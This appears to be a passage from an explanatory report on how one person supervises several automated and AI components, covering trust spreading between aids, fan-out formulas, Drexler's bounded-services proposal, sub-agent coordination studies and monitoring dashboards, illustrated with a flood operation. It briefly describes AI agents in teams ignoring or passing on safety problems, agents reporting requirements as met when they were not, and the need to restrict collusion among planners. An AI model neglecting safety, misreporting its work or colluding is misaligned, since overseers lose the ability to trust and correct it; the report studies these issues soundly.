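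One study directly compared adaptive and adaptable automation in a simulated process plant. After three hours of training, 36 people worked in both quiet and noise. One group chose the level of automation themselves, while the system changed it in response to events for a second group and in response to performance for a third. No arrangement clearly improved performance. People who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

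Supporters of adaptive automation argue that an overloaded person has no attention to spare for reorganising the work. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* applied the same reasoning to a single vehicle, predicting that automatic changes in steering would reduce workload because drivers could concentrate on the road. Supporters of adaptable automation argue that people can better predict a system whose authority they have set themselves. This follows from the trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman described, because an unannounced change in the level of automation saves work but makes the automation less predictable.

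A workload trigger could give the detector more authority just as its error rate rises, because a storm that increases the flood coordinator's workload also blurs the footage. A safer rule would combine both approaches. For example, the coordinator could agree in advance that the detector may redirect drones, but not boats, once 20 alarms are waiting, and that it loses this permission in heavy rain. Automation can also hand tasks back when little is happening, to keep the person alert.

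### When distrust of one component spreads

A coordinator who sees the message drafter make an embarrassing mistake may start double-checking the image detector as well. According to system-wide trust theory, people treat several automated aids as one system, so a faulty aid lowers their trust in reliable ones. With component-specific trust, people instead judge each aid on its own record.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid of varying reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience with both aids into one estimate of reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that one bad aid out of two makes up half the system,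 which might explain the result. But Rice and Geels later found a similar effect with four gauges and no competing task.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used up to eight gauges. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes the same set-up, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven made no errors. The faulty aid produced either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error made people use the seven error-free aids less, but false alarms had a larger effect, reducing both compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when an aid is silent).

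The flood coordinator has another reason to care about the detector's threshold, because a lower one finds more people but produces more false alarms, and the resulting distrust may spread to the route planner. Telling people the error rate may not fix this. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who knew the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more than those who did not, but trust was no lower when the rate was high. Knowing the rate seems to have reassured people without helping them match their trust to the kind of error they could expect.

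Distrust also spreads between devices with different functions, at least in imagined scenarios. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to rate their trust in the automation on a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also had less trust in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear. A survey of 120 people about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning gave a similar result. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust, but age, gender and experience did not predict the loss.

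Such a reaction may be reasonable. A fault in the oxygen masks could be a sign of poor maintenance, which would also affect the landing gear. In the gauge experiments, the non-faulty aids were perfectly reliable, so distrusting them hurt performance, but participants could learn this only from experience.

Some people judge each component separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators lost trust in an unreliable subsystem but not in the other two. The operators worked over several days and could run each subsystem by hand. By contrast, most studies that find system-wide trust are short, and many put participants under time pressure or give them a second task. Lopez and colleagues suggest that experience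 and freedom to choose help people distinguish between components, but no experiment has isolated either factor.

In an experiment by Kluck and colleagues, people's distrust of one drone spread to others in a group of four, even when the drones differed in colour, wing shape and size. Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on each component's performance, which helped them distinguish between components but did not stop one bad component from lowering trust in the rest.

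Lopez and colleagues used voices instead, having 82 participants adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home through either one voice assistant or a separate assistant for each room. After working faultlessly at first, the living-room control began to fail 40% of the time. Trust in it fell by more than 20 points out of 100 in both groups. Trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65 with one voice but stayed about the same with four.

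When the system used one voice, a fault in one component changed people's opinions of the others, which the researchers interpret as system-wide trust. But people seemed to think better of the working components by comparison with the faulty one. Distrust didn't spread in either group, so the experiment doesn't show that separate voices stop it from spreading. The number of voices also didn't significantly affect how often people used each control.

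Averages may also hide opposite reactions. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which some people let distrust of one agent spread to another, some judged each agent separately, and some trusted one agent more because the other was worse. The first reaction was more common than the third. An interface might therefore need to correct different errors for different supervisors.

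When a single general model does several jobs, it is harder to say how far people should carry their judgement of it from one job to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would require. A coordinator whose allocator and message drafter run on the same model has some reason to carry a judgement over from one to the other. But well-written messages are weak evidence that the model handles logistics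 well, and because people update slowly, a mistaken first impression can last for much of an emergency.

A coordinating agent can make similar errors on the supervisor's behalf. In experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents stopped checking teammates with good records. After a failure, some models rechecked only the teammate responsible, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Agents that kept checking everything used more resources, and they failed more often through indecision than through misplaced trust. Anyone planning to use a coordinating agent could plant a component failure in a rehearsal to see which components the agent rechecks.

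### Drexler's case for bounded services

The flood operation uses components with bounded jobs because that suits one emergency. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could and should take this form. He describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of these services is developing new ones, so the collection could become as capable as a general agent without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

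*The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies this idea to large language models. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and separate components carry out its parts. In the flood, several planners might each draft a search of the town, and a critic might flag a draft that leaves Mill Lane until after dark. The coordinator would then pick a plan and release it to the drones and boats with a deadline and a fuel budget.

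Drexler's argument for safety depends on this separation. A planner that only writes proposals cannot carry them out, so a harmful plan would still have to get past critics, the person choosing, and whatever monitors the execution. Developers can make collusion harder by building these systems in different ways and restricting what they can communicate to one another.

The main objection is that general agents will outcompete such arrangements. Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An autonomous agent doesn't have to wait for a person, so a company or army that requires human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents become more capable because they can choose what data to gather, calculations to run and experiments to try. A single agent might also coordinate tasks better. If it ran the whole flood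 operation, it might notice that the allocator was ignoring a district because the route planner had skipped it.

Drexler replies that techniques for building a capable general agent would also improve the services, so combining everything into one agent adds little. Services can experiment and act quickly within their own tasks, while people choose between plans, where a short delay usually does less harm. He allows that someone may still build general agents, and argues that advanced services could help defend against dangerous ones.

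The reply is convincing when decisions are few and their effects last a long time. Approving a boat takes nine seconds, which is short compared with the trip, and a drone can avoid a power line without asking anyone. The reply is weaker when there are many decisions. At nine seconds each, the coordinator can check an hour's 67 alarms in about ten minutes, but 6,700 would take almost 17 hours. The coordinator would then have to approve rules instead of individual cases, or let the detector act alone.

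Developments since 2019 support parts of both positions. Agents are now usually built on general models, but in the coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, people still made most of the planning decisions, even though the same model could have proposed, chosen and executed a plan. Drexler's separate roles therefore remain possible, though when general models fill them, only permissions keep them separate. A coordinator who wants independent criticism of a search plan would at least have to run the critic on a different model from the planner, and check on past floods whether the two tend to miss the same things.

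## How many components one person can supervise

One person can supervise only so many components, because each one needs some attention. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers expressed this limit as a formula for fan-out, the number of components one person can keep working effectively at once.

### The fan-out formula

The formula in Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses a robot's neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long the robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long it then needs a person's attention before it can work alone again. In their example, a robot drives in a given compass direction and makes good progress until it meets an obstacle, such as a tree, where it stops and waits.

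A component that alternates between the two has a cycle of NT + IT, and needs the person for IT of that. It therefore takes up a share of IT / (NT + IT) of the person's attention. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone-route planner works alone for 12 minutes and then needs the coordinator for 3. During those 12 minutes, the coordinator can attend to four other planners for 3 minutes each. Counting the first planner, one person could therefore supervise five (12 / 3 + 1).

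Fan-out rises if components can work alone for longer (their neglect time) or need less of the person's time when they stop. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that a longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Halving a robot's speed lengthens its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but no work gets done sooner. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than it saves. Neglect time also depends on the person, since people who distrust a robot intervene before it needs help. If distrust of the image detector spreads to the route planner, the coordinator can supervise fewer components even though the planner works as well as before.

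Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell whether someone is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out first and calculating interaction time from it. Researchers can give someone more robots than they can handle and count at intervals how many are working acceptably. If the average is five and the neglect time is 12 minutes, the interaction time is 12 / (5 − 1) = 3 minutes. Researchers can also add robots one by one until performance stops improving. That method needs many trials, and performance may stop improving for reasons other than the person's limited attention. For example, a third robot is useless if there are only two targets to reach.

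### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that a component gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT) for when it does not:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A component may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If each planner in the example waits one minute per cycle, fan-out falls from five to four (12 / 4 + 1). The time a supervisor takes to catch up on a component's situation counts as interaction time (IT).

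To find out how long such waits last, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military and piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking ground targets. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13, using one of four planning aids. The simplest aid was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

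Once participants had selected an aircraft that needed help, they took 82 seconds on average to give it a solution. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When participants had not noticed the problem, the wait averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of the total delay in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning aid. The 36% drop was for the most automated aid, which should have made queues almost irrelevant, but participants still overlooked aircraft that needed them. The aid that suggested changes did badly in the busier sessions. Participants kept trying to perfect the schedule to avoid predicted bottlenecks and lost track of the aircraft.

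The exact reductions are uncertain because only three people used each aid. The revised formula is also stricter than it needs to be. While one component waits in the queue, the supervisor is usually working on another, so the formula counts the same minute as both interaction and waiting. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

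### Why waits grow with the number of components

Waiting time rises with every component added, so designers cannot measure it once and put that number into the formula. The following table shows this for route planners that need help at random moments, with an average neglect time of 12 minutes and an average interaction time of 3 minutes. It uses a standard queueing model, originally for one mechanic who repairs several machines, in which both times vary widely around their averages.

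| Planners | Share of time the coordinator is busy | Average wait in the queue | Planners working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 minutes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |

Going from five planners to eight adds only 0.7 working planners on average, because the extra ones spend most of their time in the queue. With three planners, the wait of 1.4 minutes gives a fan-out of 3.7, but adding a fourth raises the wait to 2.4 minutes and lowers the fan-out to 3.2, which is too low for four. By this strict standard the coordinator can supervise three planners, compared with five under the original formula. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Using that threshold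 as a more lenient standard would allow four planners.

The table unrealistically assumes that the coordinator notices every request at once and that each interaction takes as long with eight planners as with one. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, catching up on its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. Planning depends little on the number of robots, but choosing takes longer when there are more to compare.

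Software can choose which robot the person helps next, though a bad rule may be worse than taking robots in turn. If the rule is to help whichever robot is making the least progress, one with a broken wheel will always come first, even when the best response is to abandon it. Automatic selection may also make it slower for the person to get back into the robot's situation, since they don't know why it was selected. Olsen and Goodrich consider this step probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. A good interface can shorten it, and developers using the one in *ParallelPilot* handled about one extra agent.

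### Components that differ or depend on each other

Both versions of the formula assume identical, independent components, and the flood coordinator's are neither. Differences between components are easy to include, because their shares of attention can simply be added up. With invented times for the four components, the calculation looks like this:

| Component | Neglect time | Interaction time | Share of attention |
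|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-route planner | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 20% |
| Image detector | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 33% |
| Supply allocator | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 25% |
| Message drafter | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10% |

The total is 88%, so one person can in theory supervise all four, but would be busy for much more than 70% of the time. Switching between different components also takes longer than switching between copies of the same one because, as Olsen and Goodrich note, the person has to remember what this kind of robot can do as well as what it was doing.

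Dependencies between components are harder to include. After correcting a route, the coordinator should also check the detector and the allocator, which depend on it. If these checks add two minutes to every interaction with the planner, the planner's share of the coordinator's attention rises from 20% to 29%, and the total across all components reaches 98%.

A component's neglect time also depends on the other components. The allocator may run unattended for 12 minutes in normal conditions, but if the planner skips a district, the allocator's results become unacceptable immediately, without alerting the supervisor. Requests for help tend to arrive together, since one storm can affect every component. The queues are then longer than in the table, which assumes that components need help independently.

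Dependencies can also save attention. With a play such as "Search and reach", the coordinator instructs four components at once instead of briefing each one. The formula therefore cannot give a general answer to how many components one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell found in earlier simulations that one person could supervise from 1 to 12 aircraft or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles could do by themselves.

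### When an agent should ask for help

The robot at the tree has to wait for a person, but an AI agent that lacks information can often look for it or do something else in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) built a mathematical model of several such agents sharing one person's attention.

Suppose the message drafter has no information on whether a shelter accepts pets. It can search earlier messages, ask the coordinator, or translate the parts of the announcement that don't mention pets. The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can make one search or complete one unit of other work. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent can keep working or searching while its question waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

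Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds an answer that is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21%, 14% and 8%, so at some point another search is no longer worthwhile.

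The aim is to minimise the total penalty from four things: the time until each task is finished, weighted by its urgency; the searches; the interruptions when agents submit questions; and the person's time spent answering. For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether the agent should search again or ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask earlier, because it can work while it waits for the answer. Two equally uncertain agents may therefore need to ask at different times, which the common rule of thumb that an agent should ask when it is uncertain enough does not account for.

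Wang and colleagues also proved that no policy that assesses each agent only by its own situation can be optimal in general. For example, suppose each answer takes one minute. The message drafter has stopped work and loses 2 points for every minute it waits. The route planner also has a question, but it can do two minutes of other work before it starts losing 5 points per minute. The coordinator should answer the drafter first and the planner in the second minute, so that the planner loses no time.

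Now suppose the supply allocator also sends a question. Like the planner, it has two minutes of other work to do, and each minute it waits after that loses 5 points. If the coordinator still answers the drafter first, either the planner or the allocator gets its answer a minute late, which loses 5 points. If the coordinator answers the drafter last, the drafter waits two extra minutes, which loses 4. The coordinator should therefore answer the planner or the allocator first, even though the drafter's and planner's own situations haven't changed. A priority score based only on each component's own situation would rank the drafter and the planner in the same order in both cases.

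Finding the best plan for every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which calculates the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks together. The difference measures how much two tasks delay each other by sharing a person, and the policy uses these differences to estimate the cost of larger sets.

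For example, take three equally urgent questions that each need one minute and leave the agent nothing else to do. Alone, each question is finished after one minute. Two together are finished after one and two minutes, a total of three, so sharing the person adds one minute. For all three questions, the individual times total three minutes, and each of the three pairs adds one more. The result is six minutes, which matches the sum of the actual finishing times of one, two and three minutes.

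The policy is optimal when at most two questions remain unresolved. When only the person can provide the missing answers, its cost is at most twice the optimum. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. In a further test, AI agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed every purchasing task correctly, and the policy had the lowest average cost in every setting.

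These savings depend on simplifying assumptions. The software has accurate figures for each search's chance of success and each task's urgency. Answers are always correct, and the tasks affect each other only by competing for attention. The person is equally likely to be available in every period, never tires, and needs no time to refocus after switching tasks. A flood coordinator's actual savings could be quite different. But the advice to let agents continue with other work while they wait, and to withdraw questions they have resolved, doesn't depend on exact numbers.

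### How many agents people run in practice

Most people who use AI agents still run one at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the most Codex agents each user had working at once during a week in June 2026. Agents counted as working at once if they were in separate threads and their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

Most users never had two agents working at once (67% of those with organisational accounts and 64% of individual users), and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, only 11% of users ran a single agent at a time, and 29% ran five or more at some point in the week. OpenAI's employees know the tool well and have no usage limits, so Johnston and colleagues treat their use as a sign of what agent use may become, not as typical.

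These peaks don't measure fan-out, because someone may start five agents before lunch and review them one by one in the afternoon. The count also doesn't show whether the work was good. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 agent hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

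*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found even more agent work. It reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the company's research organisation.

The people instructing these agents cannot keep up with them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for human input. At that rate, an average of one agent in five open sessions is working. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

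*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, sets out how long people would need to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to choose what to read, and the agents give them little help. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as for help in an emergency.

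Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents, reviewing their performance, or setting up one agent to sort other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. It takes attention that the fan-out formula doesn't count, though some of it may save attention later. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed the same problem with robots that run by themselves for a while but need constant reprogramming. Such robots run by themselves for only a small part of the total time once engineering time is included.

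### Whether idle agents are a problem

An agent that waits for 80% of a session may not be wasting much. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A factory owner may want an expensive machine to run all day, but a waiting software agent costs little, and the session may be open only because its user is in a meeting or asleep.

The model by Wang and colleagues supports this objection, since it penalises delays to tasks according to their urgency and has no penalty for an idle agent. Little harm is done if an agent waits overnight with a draft nobody needs until Friday. A ten-minute wait by an allocator may do serious harm if people are sitting on a roof, and a drone that hovers while it waits also drains its battery.

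Some waiting is useful when human attention is the scarce resource, because a person with several finished results to review always has something to do. In the queueing table, a coordinator with eight planners is busy 97% of the time, but only because a planner that needs help waits almost ten minutes for it. An office that wants to get the most from its staff might accept such waits, at least until people tire. An emergency operation needs a coordinator who is sometimes free, so that waits stay short.

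The 80% figure suggests that Anthropic's employees would get little more output by starting more agents unless each agent needed less attention, but it doesn't show that they run too many.

### Putting a coordinator between the person and the components

A supervisor can get past the limit by working through coordinating agents, or swarm controllers in the case of vehicles, instead of directly with each component. These agents take the person's instructions and handle most requests. If one person can supervise four coordinating agents and each agent can manage five components, the total is 20 components. The fan-out formula still applies to the person, but the units are now the coordinating agents. Each agent probably needs more time per interaction than a single component would, because each report covers more work.

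The largest demonstration with vehicles comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms at military training sites built to resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the final field exercise, in which one commander directed a swarm of about a hundred air and ground vehicles. The commander assigned tactics to groups, and software determined where each vehicle went. Estimates of the commander's workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

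The exercise shows that a trained person can direct a hundred vehicles outside a simulator. Much of the work consisted of choosing tactics for groups, so the exercise doesn't show that one person can pay attention to a hundred vehicles. The commander came from the team that built the system, so the results are little evidence of how an average operator would perform. The commander was also often overloaded, which suggests little attention was left for a serious surprise.

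An AI agent that coordinates other agents for a person can do so badly. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, in which a lead agent can create sub-agents and divide a task among them. They ran 354 programming tasks with this ability on and again with it off, so that one agent did everything.

Sub-agents sometimes helped with large tasks. On 26 tasks that required building a complete software project from a description, Codex's success rate rose from 35% to 58% with sub-agents and Claude Code's from 58% to 65%, while Kimi Code's fell from 58% to 46%. On 100 smaller tasks that involved fixing a single problem, Codex stayed at 71%, but Claude Code fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. With so few large tasks, and one run per task in each mode, the differences for individual products could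 be partly due to chance.

The drawbacks were more consistent. Using sub-agents generally increased the amount of text processed, up to about threefold, depending on the product and the type of task. It also rarely saved time, even though the sub-agents worked in parallel. Runs with sub-agents took longer in 11 of 12 comparisons across four of the five sets of tasks.

A lead agent can waste its team's work. In one case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. The lead agent wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Two sub-agents reported back within ten minutes, but the lead did nothing with their results. The other 18 were still working when time ran out, and the lead never combined or tested the parts. The final program passed 92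 of 440 tests.

A supervisor watching that run would have seen 20 busy agents and no requests for help. The equivalent in the flood is a coordinating agent that waits for every district's search to finish before sending the first boat. Neglect time looks long because no agent has asked for anything, although performance has already fallen below an acceptable level. The supervisor has to compare the lead agent's plan with the time elapsed to notice the problem, because the number of active components doesn't reveal it.

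Li and colleagues grouped the failures into four areas: dividing up the task, managing its execution, keeping track of the overall context, and combining work in shared files. Most of these are also familiar to managers of people. Sub-agents were useful when they did complementary parts of a job, tried alternative solutions, or independently checked the lead agent's work. Searching separate districts divides well into complementary parts, but allocating a shared pool of boats does not, because each decision changes what is left for the others.

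Teams of agents can also neglect safety where a single agent would not. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) attributed much of this difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team, but group chats and mutual criticism did not.

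When handing the operation to a coordinating agent, the flood coordinator can therefore tell it to make one agent responsible for checking whether any district has dropped out of the search. That agent should report to the flood coordinator even if every other component has marked its work complete. The flood coordinator then has one more agent to supervise, but no longer has to rely on four components to notice a problem that none of them is responsible for.

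## Displays for monitoring several components

Even with an agent watching for skipped districts, the flood coordinator needs a screen to follow the operation. It must show the state of every component at a glance and highlight the one that needs attention. It must also remind the coordinator what that component was doing and why, and give access to the evidence behind each summary.

The obvious layout has one panel per component, but four panels could show four green lights while wind kept the drones away from the old town. A table with a row for each district makes the gap visible. At 17:10 it might look like this:

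| District | Drone-route planner | Image detector | Supply allocator | Message drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | Searched at 16:40 | People on a roof, 80% | Boat 1 on its way | Crew informed |
| Mill Lane | Searched at 16:15, no return flight planned | One sighting, 60% | No boat assigned | Nothing to send |
| Old town | Skipped because of wind | No footage | No boat assigned | Nothing to send |

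The detector's entry for the old town has to read "no footage", because "nobody found" would suggest that the detector had examined some.

A short list above the table could show what needs the coordinator's attention, ordered by how soon a delay would do harm. The old town would come first because the 18:00 deadline is only 50 minutes away, followed by a public warning that awaits approval. Selecting the old town would show the coordinator's last instruction and everything that has changed since. One more click would show the wind readings and the route that the planner rejected, so the coordinator could judge whether another drone could get through.

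*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a similar layered display for teams of AI agents, with a hierarchy of goals and a way to resolve conflicts between agents. More detailed evidence comes from software development, where people already run several agents in parallel.

### ParallelPilot

A team at Microsoft Research built *ParallelPilot* after interviewing 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, most often three. They overlooked agents' questions and forgot what they had asked for. One went back to an earlier window and couldn't remember or find the instructions given there. The team derived a framework from the ways the developers coped, and called it PILOT after the initials of its five practices.

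| Practice | What developers did | Equivalent in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Split the work into small tasks, prepared instructions and picked one task to watch closely | Choose the districts and mark the one to check first |
| Isolate | Kept agents from changing the same files | Keep two plays from claiming the same boat |
| Log | Kept notes on decisions, attempts and remaining work | Record why the planner skipped a district |
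| Observe | Arranged windows so that a glance could reach every session | Keep the table of districts in view |
| Triage | Watched for finished work, questions, errors and unexpected delays | Deal first with the request that can least afford to wait |

The developers had particular trouble with triage. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which called for an immediate response. Coding agents can often work on separate parts of a program, and one developer found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. This isolation is the hardest practice to apply in the flood case, because the detector cannot work without the planner's footage.

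The tool has three parts. A planning interface reads the tasks and the code, then draws a graph showing which tasks need each other's results and which would change the same files. It then proposes a schedule that the developer can edit. A run-logger keeps each session's history as a full record, a summary of decisions and progress, and a one-line version.

The third part, an ambient dashboard, sorts the tasks into done, running and next, and can stay open on a spare screen. A task's card turns yellow and blinks if its agent asks a question, runs into an error or stays inactive for too long. The card shows a one-line description of the problem and a link to the agent's own window, where the developer replies. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task counts as done only after the developer confirms the result. Under the same rule in the flood, a district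 would not count as searched just because a drone had completed its route.

Sixteen developers tested ParallelPilot in two coding sessions of up to 20 minutes each, using it in one session and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in the other. Each session had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and a pair in which one task depended on the other. The researchers varied which project and which setup came first.

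| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

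Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at their peak. The differences in perceived control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant. Sixteen participants are too few to rule out a modest improvement in either, but the improvement in noticing was much larger.

Participants' comments help explain this contrast. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer has to look at the code to judge whether a busy agent is taking the right approach. Some participants had also kept track of the details by doing the bookkeeping that the tool took over. One described handing it over as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less inclined to ask follow-up questions once the plan was on the screen. When asked which setup made results easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot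 and three chose the setup without it.

The dashboard may not account for most of the 63%. The experiment tested all three parts together, and participants who reported greater improvements in planning and coordination also tended to have greater gains in throughput. Improvements in monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not detectably with getting more done. These correlations are exploratory, but they fit the idea that much of the benefit came from a good division of work before the agents started.

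The throughput figure also counts tasks the agents had implemented, whether or not anyone had reviewed the code. The researchers checked that the changes existed, but participants did not have to inspect them. A developer who reads every change before accepting it would probably gain less. All the participants worked at the company that built the tool, which may have raised their ratings but is less likely to have affected how many tasks they completed.

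### Judging the work behind a summary

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, examined how a display can help people judge an agent's work. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web and lists its steps beside screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed. The information was on the screen, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

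The second study tested three shorter formats. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing how well the agent carried out each step. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed between formats.

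For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants used either this display or the standard one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, although in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident in these mistakes with the new one, at 4.8 on a seven-point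 scale compared with 3.6.

The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported it as met. The flood display could mislead the coordinator in the same way if "searched" meant only that the planner had reported a completed flight. It should mark a district as searched only if usable footage of that district exists.

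In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Each desk opens into a timeline, an activity feed, files and technical records. Eight participants answered questions about recorded sessions, such as how an agent had spent its time or what files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with this interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard, a 38% reduction. Accuracy was 93% with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% with the dashboard explains part of that gap.

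The questions in the AgentGUI study could be answered from the record, and the instructions pointed participants to the right part of the screen. Participants therefore had to find out what an agent had done, whereas those in the controlled Microsoft study had to judge whether it was right. A clear layout seems to help more with finding out what an agent did than with judging it. Both studies used sessions that had already ended, so neither tested live supervision.

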